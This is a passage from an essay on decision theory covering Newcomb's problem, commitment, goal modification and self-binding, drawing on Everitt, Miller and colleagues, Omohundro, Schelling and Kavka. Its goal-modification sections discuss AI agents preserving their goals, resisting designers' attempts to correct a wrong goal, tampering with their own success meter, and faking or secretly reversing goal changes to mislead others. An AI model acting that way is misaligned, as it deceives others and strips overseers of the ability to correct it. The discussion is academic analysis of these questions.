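Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box. That could be true of someone, so it isn't an impossible supposition. It would also mean that the son needn't have children, because his father's choice doesn't depend on what kind of person the son is. However, it would make FDT much more like Gauthier's view that rational acts are those that come from the best disposition.

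Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, but it still matters to an agent choosing what to install. Until someone solves it, a programmer can build an FDT agent only for situations where somebody has already worked out what depends on what.

### A causal theorist who takes one box

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended two-boxing from 1976 but changed his mind decades later, when the usual reply that the predictor rewards irrationality began to sound self-pitying to him. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should one-box, and that they can do so without assuming backwards causation or impossible suppositions.

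His argument depends on separating a decision from the act that carries it out. He defines a decision as the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the act nearly always match, although neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause. Ellery Eells had earlier suggested that this cause is some unknown factor that separately influences the predictor's forecast and the agent's decision. On Eells's account, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she should two-box.

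Spohn suggests that the common cause is the decision itself. If the predictor works by detecting her decision, then deciding to one-box causes both him to fill the box and her to take only that box. Deciding to one-box therefore has much better effects than deciding to two-box, so CDT recommends it. All the arrows in Spohn's diagram represent ordinary causation that runs forwards in time.

Spohn uses smoking to illustrate how his view differs from EDT. In the usual medical version, he agrees with other causal theorists that someone who wants to smoke may as well do so. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not want to smoke, and so would not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem is like this second case.

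Yudkowsky and Soares mention Spohn as a forerunner of FDT. In his diagram, however, the decision is a mental event at a particular time, whereas in theirs the output of the decision procedure is a mathematical fact. He therefore can't recommend one-boxing when the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, while an FDT agent would one-box there if the predictor had modelled the agent's procedure. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

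The obvious objection is that people usually hear about the game only after the predictor has made his forecast, when it is too late for a new commitment to affect it. Spohn answers that a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and may discover this only when she thinks about the matter. Similarly, most people have never considered whether polar bears live in the African wild, yet they already believe that none do. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

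This part is weak, because having a settled belief about bears is different from having decided how to act in a game one has never heard of. It also doesn't help the CDT program that the predictor scanned yesterday, since that program had no commitment to one-box at the time.

Someone who had such a commitment would still have to act on it with the $1,000 in front of her. Spohn says that really deciding includes refusing to reconsider. So if she would reconsider on seeing the money, she had not decided in his sense, and her apparent decision to one-box could not have caused an accurate predictor to fill the box.

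## Changing the goal itself

If Parfit's hitchhiker trains herself to pay the stranger, or adopts a decision rule that requires it, she still wants to keep her $1,000. If she instead comes to value keeping her word as much as $2,000, paying is the best act for her even under CDT, and she won't want to drop the habit of paying when she reaches town.

An agent can therefore make commitments by changing its goal, but it can also lose what it originally cared about. The simplest argument implies that an agent should leave its goal alone.

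### Why an agent would normally keep its goal

An agent that maximises a utility function U has to use U to decide whether to replace U. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a machine that has the goal of maximising paperclips and considers changing it to maximising thumbtacks. It still has the paperclip goal when it chooses, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. With the new goal it would spend its materials on thumbtacks, so it keeps the old one. Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goal for this reason.

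This reasoning assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a different goal would change its behaviour. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens when either assumption fails.

In their models, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it receives a utility between 0 and 1, which depends on what it has done and observed so far, and each step counts for less than the one before by a constant factor γ. Unlike in the usual setup, each act changes the agent as well as the world. In one model, the agent picks the policy it will follow from the next step on. In the other, it picks the utility function it will have from the next step on, and its later self then does whatever is best by that function. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, except to its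 beliefs.

The two models are closer than they look, because every policy maximises some utility function, as Tyler's wrapper shows.

Everitt and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of agent by how they value the future. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges every step by its present utility function, but predicts that it will follow its present policy however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also judges every step by its present utility function, but predicts that its later self will act on whatever policy or goal it then has.

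Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose its original function returns 1 for each win and 0 otherwise, and that it wins 60% of its games with this function but would win only 10% with the replacement. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the games after the change have a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

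| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will then give every game the highest score, whether it wins or loses. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change.

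Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. For a hedonistic agent, always installing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent calculates the same value whichever modification it makes. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its acts under every policy it later installs are just as good by its original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, or install a policy that would behave badly in situations that never arise.

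In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that an optimal agent will not modify itself, assuming that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues later pointed out that his result also holds for an ignorant agent, which may damage itself if it breaks ties differently. Their own theorem doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties.

It is better to say that the hedonistic agent never had the goal of winning at chess than to treat it as a counterexample to the argument for keeping one's goal. Miller and colleagues take the same view of a machine that tampers with an internal meter recording its success. They conclude that the machine's goal was always a high reading, and that its designers were mistaken about what its goal was.

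Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents perform well almost by definition, since they maximise the quantity that measures performance. They also warn that if designers give such an agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it.

The theorem also relies on the assumption that what the agent expects to observe depends on its actions in the world but not on how it has modified itself. Hibbard similarly assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Both assumptions are reasonable for a program playing chess against an opponent that sees only its moves. They are false in the hitchhiker's case, because the stranger looks at what the hitchhiker wants before deciding whether to drive her.

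### When others respond to the goal

Omohundro allowed for three exceptions to goal preservation, which Miller and colleagues describe. An agent may care directly about what form its utility function takes. It may need to save the resources that storing the function takes up. Or it may want to influence other agents, for example by adding a desire for costly revenge and showing this to a possible attacker. Miller and colleagues develop the last of these, and list three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where an AI would want to change its utility function:

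1. The AI expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it changes.
2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

Only the first condition matters to the agent, and the other two explain how the first could be true. An AI far more powerful than any other agent wouldn't need to care how others treated it, so it would probably keep its goal.

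Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can be met, because in some situations the best behaviour for an agent with the goal U includes changing U. This can seem impossible, since an agent that would do better, by U, if it behaved like someone with the goal U′ could apparently behave that way and keep U. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot someone and destroy everything she values unless she changes her utility function. She can't satisfy him just by behaving differently, because he isn't looking at her behaviour.

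The stranger in the desert cares whether the hitchhiker will actually pay, but he has to predict this before giving the ride. A hitchhiker who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can therefore get the ride only by being someone who will want to pay when the time comes.

Even agents that meet repeatedly may still have reason to make such changes, because others will rely less on the reputation of an agent that can change its goal at will. Such an agent has less to lose by breaking a promise, since it can win back trust by visibly making itself honest. Miller and colleagues add that if everyone knows an agent could make itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious. They compare the agent to someone who could cast a recognisable truth-telling spell on herself before a first date or a criminal trial, but doesn't.

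But complete honesty isn't always the best goal to adopt. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who can't tell raids the surrounding fields. Suppose the agent loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows the agent can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields, so the agent loses 20 every time. If everyone knows the agent can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. The agent then loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average.

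### Coming to want to cooperate

Duncan MacIntosh thinks that changing one's goal succeeds where Gauthier's constrained maximiser fails. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she faced earlier, she keeps her old preferences and merely becomes disposed to cooperate with people like her. In *Preference's Progress* (1991), MacIntosh objects that once the other person has chosen, her disposition can only cost her $100. If a disposition is rational when having it benefits her, she should now switch to a disposition to defect. If she can't switch, the disposition forces her to cooperate, and she isn't choosing rationally.

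MacIntosh's agent changes what she wants. Suppose she comes to value cooperating with like-minded people at an extra $150. When she meets one, cooperating is now worth $450 to her if the other person cooperates (up from $300) and $150 if he doesn't (up from nothing). Defecting is still worth $400 and $100 in those two cases. She cooperates because it is the best way to get what she now wants, and she has no leftover preference that gives her a reason to change back. Both steps are rational by the ordinary standard, since each serves the preferences she has when she takes it.

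She has to choose her new preferences carefully, because moving mutual cooperation to the top of her ranking, above defecting against a cooperator, may not be enough to make her cooperate. MacIntosh gives the four outcomes values of 40 for mutual cooperation, 30 for defecting alone, 20 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating alone. If the two people choose in secret and she thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, both choices are worth 25 to her. Her preferences then don't settle what she will do, and the same is true of the other person if their preferences match hers.

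He therefore proposes preferences that depend on the other person's character. She should prefer to defect against people who cooperate with everyone or with no one, and against anyone she expects to defect. She should prefer to cooperate with people whose preferences lead them to choose as she does, and she should value cooperating with them for its own sake. If the other person hasn't changed his preferences, hers don't let him exploit her, so she can adopt them without waiting for him.

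MacIntosh argues that people use their old preferences to choose new ones. He is responding to the objection that people who can choose their preferences would pick ones that are easy to satisfy, such as a passionate desire to cooperate with everybody. He replies that someone who wants to spend as little time in jail as possible gets no closer to that by becoming easily pleased. MacIntosh's agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, whereas the objection describes a hedonistic one.

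According to MacIntosh, a set of preferences is rational to have if you couldn't satisfy it better by having a different set. This is a self-recommendation test for goals instead of decision rules. The ordinary preferences in a Prisoner's Dilemma fail it when others can see them, because someone who has them would get more of what she wants by having different ones.

MacIntosh regards nuclear deterrence as the same kind of problem. Someone who hates doing harm may be able to prevent an attack only by being ready to retaliate, even though retaliating would only do harm once deterrence had failed. On his approach, she should come to want to retaliate if attacked. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will then be the best way to satisfy her new preferences.

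MacIntosh's claim is easier to accept than Gauthier's verdict on Parfit's coconut case, in which a man refuses a threat and dies. Gauthier thinks the refusal is rational because the man once had good reason to become someone who ignores threats. MacIntosh doesn't say that the man has a reason to die while he still prefers to live. But if the man has come to care more about defying threats than about his life, then defying them is what he wants. We can think this a terrible thing to want without thinking that he is mistaken to pursue it.

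The drawback is that MacIntosh gets no further than Parfit on the original question. He accepts that even when adopting new preferences best satisfied a person's old ones, cooperating does not. On his view, a hitchhiker who reaches town with her old preferences unchanged still has no reason to pay.

### A firm that wants to sell too much

An example from economics shows how much an agent can gain by having the wrong goal. Two firms sell the same product, and each decides how many units to make without seeing the other's decision. The price less the cost of making a unit is 12 minus the total output of both firms. If a firm makes x units and its rival makes y, its profit is

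(12 − x − y) × x

When both firms maximise profit, each does best by making (12 − the other's output) ÷ 2 units. Both therefore make 4, and each earns (12 − 8) × 4 = 16.

Now suppose one firm visibly adopts a different goal, profit plus 3 for every unit it sells. For any given output by its rival, it now wants to make 1.5 more units. The rival sees this, expects the firm to produce more and cuts its own output. The firm ends up making 6 units and the rival 3. The margin is 12 − 9 = 3, so the rival earns 9 and the firm earns 18 in actual profit, more than it earned when profit was its only goal.

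The firm couldn't have gained by keeping its old goal and just making 6 units. A rival that took it for a profit maximiser would have made 4 units, and the firm would have earned (12 − 10) × 6 = 12. The gain comes entirely from the rival's response to the new goal, as Miller and colleagues' conditions require.

The rival can do the same. If each firm chooses the bonus that maximizes its actual profit, given the other's bonus, both pick 2.4 per unit. Each then produces 4.8 units and earns only (12 − 9.6) × 4.8 = 11.52. The firms' actual profits are below, with the row firm's first.

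| | Rival: no bonus | Rival: bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| Bonus of 2.4 | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

A firm earns more with the bonus than without it, whatever its rival does. Against a rival with the bonus, for example, it earns 11.52 if it also has the bonus and 10.24 if it pursues profit alone. Yet both firms would earn more if neither had the bonus, so their choice of goals is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

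The firms could avoid this if each had a goal that depended on the other's goal, as MacIntosh's do. Each could aim to make 3 units if the other firm had the same goal, and to maximise profit otherwise. If each could also see the other's goal, both would earn (12 − 6) × 3 = 18.

Miller and colleagues describe similar races among AIs. Two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents get nothing. If many AIs compete so fiercely that any AI slightly less effective than its peers would not survive, each may have to give more and more of its utility function to influencing others. Unless the AIs could agree on a limit, almost nothing would remain of what each originally wanted. Miller and colleagues infer that an AI's goal would partly depend on its intelligence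 and surroundings, contrary to a strong reading of the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The scenario is speculative, and Miller and colleagues stress that the AIs might not all end up with the same goal.

### Why some distortion nearly always pays

The duopoly is typical. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of the distortion raises that player's actual payoff when the other player's goal is undistorted. The distortion could be a bonus for selling, a concern for status, or a weight on the other player's payoff (altruism if positive, spite if negative). "Almost every" here means that the exceptions are so rare that arbitrarily small changes in the payoffs or the distortion can remove them.

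To see why, let t be the size of the distortion, x the player's own act and y the other's, and let π be the actual payoff. The payoff changes with t at the rate

dπ/dt = (∂π/∂x) × (dx/dt) + (∂π/∂y) × (dy/dt)

The first term is the effect of the player's own change in behaviour. At t = 0 the player is already choosing the best x, so ∂π/∂x is zero and a tiny departure from that choice barely lowers the player's payoff. The second term is the effect of the other player's response, which is nearly always nonzero. A small distortion in the right direction therefore raises the player's payoff overall.

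For example, the firm with a small bonus of 0.3 makes 4.2 units instead of 4. This would reduce its profit from 16 to 15.96 if its rival still made 4, but the rival cuts its output to 3.9, which raises the firm's profit to 16.38.

The theorem doesn't specify which direction of change in its goal benefits a player. In this market, a little spite raises a firm's profit, because a firm that wants to hurt its rival makes more units and the rival responds by making fewer. If each firm's output instead raised demand for the other's product, a little altruism would raise profit.

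Heifetz and colleagues are mainly interested in evolution. They imagine large populations in which players with higher actual payoffs become more common, either by having more children or by being imitated. Their theorem implies that such a population will not settle on maximising actual payoffs, because if nearly everyone did so, someone with a slightly distorted goal would do better. This undermines the familiar argument that competition leaves only profit maximisers in business. The theorem also gives an owner reason to hire a manager whose goal differs from her own.

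The theorem covers games in which players can adjust their acts by small amounts, as firms can adjust output. It doesn't apply directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma with two acts, where a small change in preferences may not change what a player does. Someone who values cooperating at an extra $10 will still defect for an extra $100. A larger change in preferences can still help, and Heifetz and colleagues cite a related result by the economists Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya for symmetric games with a finite number of acts. In these games, undistorted preferences will not survive selection if the players settle on an equilibrium in which everyone does the same thing, but everyone would do better by doing something else together.

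### Hidden and faked goals

If nobody can see a goal, changing it is a mistake. Suppose the firm secretly adopts the bonus of 3 while its rival still thinks it maximises profit and makes 4 units. The firm then makes 5.5 units and earns (12 − 9.5) × 5.5 = 13.75, which is less than the 16 it would have earned with its old goal. Several economists, including Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, have shown in related models that maximising actual payoffs is evolutionarily stable when preferences are completely unobservable.

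Most real goals are neither fully visible nor fully hidden. Suppose that the rival sees the firm's bonus with probability s and otherwise takes the firm for a profit maximiser, and that the firm knows which has happened. A bonus of t per unit then changes its expected profit by

s × (4t/3 − 2t²/9) − (1 − s) × t²/4

With t at 3, this is positive only if s is above about 0.53. But if t is small enough, the terms with t² hardly matter, so any chance of being seen makes some bonus worthwhile. With s at 0.1, the best bonus is only about 0.27 and adds less than 0.02 to a profit of 16. So there is still a reason to change one's goal when it is unlikely to be seen, but the gain is too small to justify much effort.

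Heifetz and colleagues find that the population still doesn't converge on maximising actual payoffs in a version of the duopoly where each player observes the other's goal with some random error. They assume the error has a maximum size, so a player can sometimes tell for certain that the other's goal is distorted. They could not prove a general theorem about noisy observation, because such games usually have many equilibria and the effect of a distortion depends on which equilibrium the players are in.

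An agent would do better still by making others believe in a change it hasn't made. If the rival believes in the bonus and makes 3 units, a firm that secretly still maximises profit will make 4.5 units instead of 6 and earn (12 − 7.5) × 4.5 = 20.25. Suppose the rival detects the pretence with probability d and then treats the firm as a profit maximiser. Pretending earns more on average than really changing if d is below about 0.53.

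A rival that can work this out has no reason to believe an announcement it can't check. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake, and AIs to make their goals easier to read. An AI might show its code, or a group of AIs might let a trusted program inspect each of them and reveal only their utility functions. An agent's behaviour also reveals its goal over time, because to mislead others it would have to act against its real interests.

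An agent could also genuinely change its goal but arrange for the change to be undone. In Miller and colleagues' example, an AI hides a virus that will later restore its old goal somewhere near its own code. Once the AI has its new goal, it will not want the old one back, so it will search for any virus its earlier self may have left. The original argument for goal preservation now applies to the new goal, which is also why changing a goal is a good commitment.

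That protection has a drawback for the original agent, because its later self may make further changes that the original goal would have ruled out. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each agreeing to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose that fighting would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 100 thumbtacks. If their shared goal gives each item half weight, giving in is worth 50 and fighting 40. They therefore give in, and the former paperclip maximiser, having agreed to both changes, now wants to get rid of paperclips.

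It could have guarded against this by including in its new goal a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But a thumbtack maximiser may not trust an ally that could stop valuing thumbtacks as soon as doing so would produce more paperclips.

### Whether a different decision rule would do instead

Miller and colleagues mention functional decision theory only in passing. It matters here because an agent that already pays the stranger or makes 6 units has less reason to change its goal.

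Suppose that the firm follows FDT and wants only profit, and that its rival forecasts its output by modelling its decision procedure. The rival will respond to a forecast of x units by making (12 − x) ÷ 2. An FDT firm treats the forecast as depending on its own procedure, so it expects a profit of

(12 − x − (12 − x)/2) × x = (12 − x) × x/2

The firm's profit is highest when x is 6, and the firm then earns 18. It would have earned the same with the bonus of 3, but here it still cares only about profit. If two FDT firms knew they were running the same procedure, each would see that its choice of x was also the other's. They would maximise (12 − 2x) × x, make 3 units each and earn 18 each, whereas two firms with bonuses would earn 11.52 each.

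This works only if the rival responds to what the firm's procedure would do. If the rival looks up the firm's goal and assumes that anyone who wants profit makes 4 units, its forecast doesn't depend on the procedure. Under FDT, the firm should then make 4 units and earn 16, and it could gain 2 by visibly adopting the bonus. The villain with the brain scanner is an even clearer case, because he demands that his victim want something different. So an FDT agent needs to change its goal when others respond to the goal itself, but often doesn't need to when they use the goal to predict what it will do.

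Where both methods work, each has an advantage. Once the rival has settled on 3 units, an FDT firm that makes 6 gives up 2.25 in profit, which anyone who agrees with Parfit will call irrational. A firm that values sales for their own sake avoids this criticism, but it keeps its new goal in every situation. If the rival goes out of business, an FDT firm will make 6 units and earn 36, while a firm that still wants its bonus of 3 will make 7.5 units and earn 33.75. It could have adopted a bonus that lapses when it has no rival, but it would have had to think of that beforehand.

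## Self-binding over time

An agent that is worried about one particular future choice can bind itself by fixing only that choice in advance. This is more limited than what a firm does when it adopts a bonus for sales, which changes what it wants in every market it enters. Self-binding can work by outside constraint or by inner resolve. Someone who doesn't want to drive home from a party can give a friend her car keys beforehand, which is an outside constraint, or she can decide beforehand not to drive and stick to it, which relies on resolve.

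Expected utility theory evaluates adopting an outside constraint like any other act, by its expected utility. If the agent will have the same preferences later and know at least as much, she will then choose whatever she would now want herself to choose, so a constraint can only hinder her. One familiar exception is that her preferences may change, so that her later self undoes her plan. The other is that someone else may react to what he expects her to do, even if her preferences stay the same. Where neither exception applies, we would expect an agent who follows a good decision theory not to need binding.

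### Plans that tomorrow's self rejects

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best plan she can today will follow it later, if she is free to reconsider and everything turns out as she expected. He concluded that she generally won't if she gives events more weight as they get nearer. A man may especially value champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason stays the same as the date approaches. But if he values the champagne more because it is close, his ranking of September's pleasures against October's will shift over time.

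Economists often use a simple model of this, called present bias, in which a person counts every later payoff at half its value, however much later it comes. Suppose a woman can fill in a tax form tomorrow, at a cost of 6 in tedium, and get a refund worth 10 the day after. The plan is worth

today: ½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = 2

tomorrow: −6 + ½ × 10 = −1

She has learned nothing new in the meantime, and the form is exactly as tedious as she expected. Her ranking changes because the tedious work is now immediate, while the refund is still in the future.

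Discounting the future doesn't cause such reversals on its own. If she multiplied the value of each payoff by a constant factor d for every day of delay, the plan would be worth d × (−6 + 10d) today and −6 + 10d tomorrow. These values always have the same sign, so she would carry out the plan if she made it. Strotz showed that, in his model, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that people follow their earlier plans.

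Decision theorists distinguish three ways to deal with a foreseeable change of mind. A naive chooser ignores it, a sophisticated chooser plans around it, and a resolute chooser sticks to the plan despite it.

| Chooser | Today | Tomorrow | Value as judged today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to fill in the form | Puts it off | 0 |
| Sophisticated, without a binding device | Expects to put it off | Puts it off | 0 |
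| Sophisticated, with a device that costs c | Buys the device if c is below 2 | Fills in the form | 2 − c |
| Resolute | Plans to fill in the form | Fills in the form | 2 |

If the tax office accepts the form on any day, the naive chooser may never send it, because every morning sending it at once is worth −1 to her and sending it the next day is worth 2. The sophisticated chooser doesn't send the form either if she has no way to bind herself, but she wastes nothing on it. If the form required a certificate that cost 1 today, the naive chooser would buy one and then not use it.

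The sophisticated chooser would give up as much as 2 today for a device that made her fill in the form. The device can leave her free to choose. If she promises a friend a forfeit worth slightly more than 1, due tomorrow unless she has done the form, then doing the form becomes the better option and she never owes the forfeit. Strotz found many such arrangements in ordinary life. People joined savings clubs that paid poor interest, and he took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

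He thought the real puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often, and he attributed it to uncertainty. Suppose there is a 25% chance that her child will be ill tomorrow, which would raise the cost of the form to 12. An unbreakable commitment is then worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25 today. A forfeit of 1.1 is worth more, about 1.36, because if the child is ill she can pay it and look after the child instead. The best device is just strong enough to overcome the temptation she foresees, so that she can still change her plans if something more serious happens.

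All these values are calculated from today's point of view, and tomorrow's self could complain about being made to do something worth −1 to her. Strotz compared the problem to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the estate and dies within the year. Each head of the family will want to restrict what his successor can do, and it is unclear whose wishes an outsider should respect. Someone who adopts a utility function as her target therefore has to decide whether to include the present bias in it. If she leaves it out, the form is worth 4 on any day, and binding herself is a way to achieve the target.

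Ivanov (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings*, accepts that a lone person's choices don't reveal which self is right, but shows that present and future selves can both prefer commitment when two people affect each other. Suppose two business partners are present-biased and give half weight to anything that happens after the current day. Each can do a job that is worth −6 to her tomorrow and 8 to each partner the day after. Tomorrow, each will value her own job at −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, so neither will do it. Today, each values her own job at ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1, so she would commit to it. If both commit, each will value the result tomorrow at −6 + ½ × 16 = 2. Tomorrow's selves would therefore rather both were committed than neither, although each would be happier still if only the other had to work.

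### Binding oneself to move someone else

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), the person who binds herself has no weakness of will. A buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and would accept much less. The buyer can announce that she won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe her, since the buyer would still gain by paying $19,000.

So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $16,001 would now leave him $1,001 worse off than walking away. His announcement is now true, and the seller can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale. Any forfeit above $4,000 would also have worked. The buyer still values the house and his money as he did before, unlike the woman with the tax form or a firm that comes to value sales.

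The buyer's bet has to meet conditions that her forfeit doesn't. The seller has to know about the bet before he decides, whereas her forfeit would get the tax form done even if she kept it secret. The seller must also be unable to undo the bet. Schelling points out that the seller could visit the third party, offer him a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if he refuses. The third party would get nothing if the sale went through at that price, so he does better to take the money. The buyer can guard against this by betting with so many people that the seller would have trouble reaching them all.

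The seller can use the same tactic. If he commits first to accepting nothing below $19,000, the buyer has to pay it. If the two send each other binding letters that cross in the post, there is no sale, even though both would have gained from one. As with the two firms that both reward themselves for sales, each would have been better off if neither could commit.

*Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces how Schelling's work on binding moved from governments to individuals. In the 1950s and 1960s he studied how a government could control what others did by restricting its own choices. From the mid-1970s, after joining a committee on substance abuse, he applied the same tactics to people trying to control themselves, and described each person as two selves in conflict. The analogy is useful because the sophisticated chooser does treat her later self as someone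 to outmanoeuvre. However, her later self can't move first, so the woman who will dislike the form tomorrow can't bind today's self not to buy the device.

### Personal rules

People also resist temptation without commitment devices. The psychiatrist George Ainslie attributes much of this to personal rules such as "never eat dessert". On his account, a person who is tempted to break her rule treats a lapse today as evidence that she will lapse on later occasions too. She therefore weighs the dessert against the health benefits of keeping the rule over time, not just the benefit of skipping dessert that evening.

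Suppose the woman with the tax form faces the same kind of chore every day, and that ten more will follow today's. Doing today's chore is worth −1 to her by itself, but each later chore she completes is worth 2 from today's point of view. Let a be the probability that she will do each later chore if she does today's, and b the probability if she doesn't. She then prefers to do today's chore if

−1 + 10 × 2 × (a − b) > 0

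which holds if a exceeds b by more than 0.05. The connection between today's choice and the later ones can be quite weak and still outweigh the temptation.

This resembles Newcomb's problem. If today's choice is only a sign of what sort of person she is, the calculation just given is evidential. A causal theorist will object that she either is or isn't the sort of person who will do the other ten chores, and that either way she is better off by 1 if she skips this one. Her later selves are like psychological twins, in that her choice can be welcome evidence that they will cooperate but can't make them do so.

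Her case differs from Newcomb's problem because her later selves exist after the choice and can remember it. If she skips a chore today, she may doubt tomorrow that she will keep the rule, and then she has less to gain by keeping it. Today's choice therefore influences later ones, so even a causal decision theorist can count the effect.

Two opposite expectations can each sustain themselves in this way. If she expects to keep going as long as she has never lapsed, she would lose the whole series by lapsing, so she keeps going. If she expects to skip every later chore whatever she does now, today's chore is worth −1 and she skips it. Her preferences don't determine which expectation she will have, so a run of good days is worth protecting. If she knows in advance which chore is the last, she will skip it, because nothing further is at stake that day. She then loses nothing later by lapsing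 the day before, and the same reasoning works back to today. Personal rules therefore suit temptations with no definite end, such as dessert.

A rule also loses its force if she can find a reason why today doesn't count. If she eats cake only on her birthday, the lapse is little evidence of what she will do on the other 364 days. But if she can find something special about any ordinary day, a and b are nearly equal and the rule no longer restrains her.

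### The toxin puzzle

A person following a personal rule has reason to resist temptation because resisting brings benefits. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case where all the benefits come from intending to act and none from acting. A billionaire offers to pay someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight. If it finds that she intends to drink the toxin, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m., and she can keep it without drinking.

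She would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But she can foresee that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin can't change that. If she expects to pour it away, she doesn't intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect that. Planning to form the intention tonight and change her mind tomorrow doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink either.

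Kavka's contract forbids her from arranging incentives to drink the toxin, such as promising her money to a political party she hates or hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. These outside constraints would have worked, so without them she has only her own resolve. She can't treat the case as Newcomb's problem either, because she has no evidence that people who drink are the ones who get paid. Either she is the first person to get the offer, or past winners drank less often than past losers.

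Kavka concludes that she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He regards an intention as a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, and she has strong reasons to intend to drink but none to drink. People can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them, and the same is true of beliefs. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention.

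The puzzle remains even if the scanner is less reliable. Wapner (2024) reworks it with a fallible lie detector and gives the accuracy of current detectors as 70% to 80%. If the detector is right 75% of the time, someone who truthfully says that she intends to drink can expect $750,000. Someone who says so falsely has a 25% chance of getting the million, so she can expect $250,000. A genuine intention would still be worth another $500,000, and it is no easier to form.

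The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* appeared in 1987, gives resolve a larger role than Kavka does. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do from one day to the next, so it is reasonable for them to settle on plans and not reopen them without good cause. In later work he asked when someone should stick to a plan she would now prefer to drop. His answer depends partly on whether, at the plan's end, she would be glad she had followed through or would regret having given up.

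The tax form differs from the toxin in how the person will later feel about having followed through. The woman who fills in the form will be glad of it the next day, when the tedium is over and she has her refund. She favors filling it in both before and after the one day of temptation. Someone who drinks the toxin will spend the evening in pain and wish that she had poured it away. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka that a rational person wouldn't drink it, and so couldn't rationally intend to.

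David Gauthier thinks she should drink. As in his account of agreements, he has her compare carrying out her plan with never having made it. Forming the intention and then drinking leaves her with $1 million and a day's illness, which is better than the nothing she would get if she never formed it. Collecting the money and then pouring the toxin away would be better still, but Gauthier holds that this option isn't available to someone who sincerely formed the intention.

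Edward McClennen reaches the same verdict through his theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). On this theory, an agent should evaluate whole plans at the start, choose the best one and stick to it. He defends this on practical grounds, because the resolute chooser gets the value of 2 from her tax form without paying for a device, while the sophisticated chooser has to pay for one or forgo that value. In the toxin case, only the resolute chooser gets the million.

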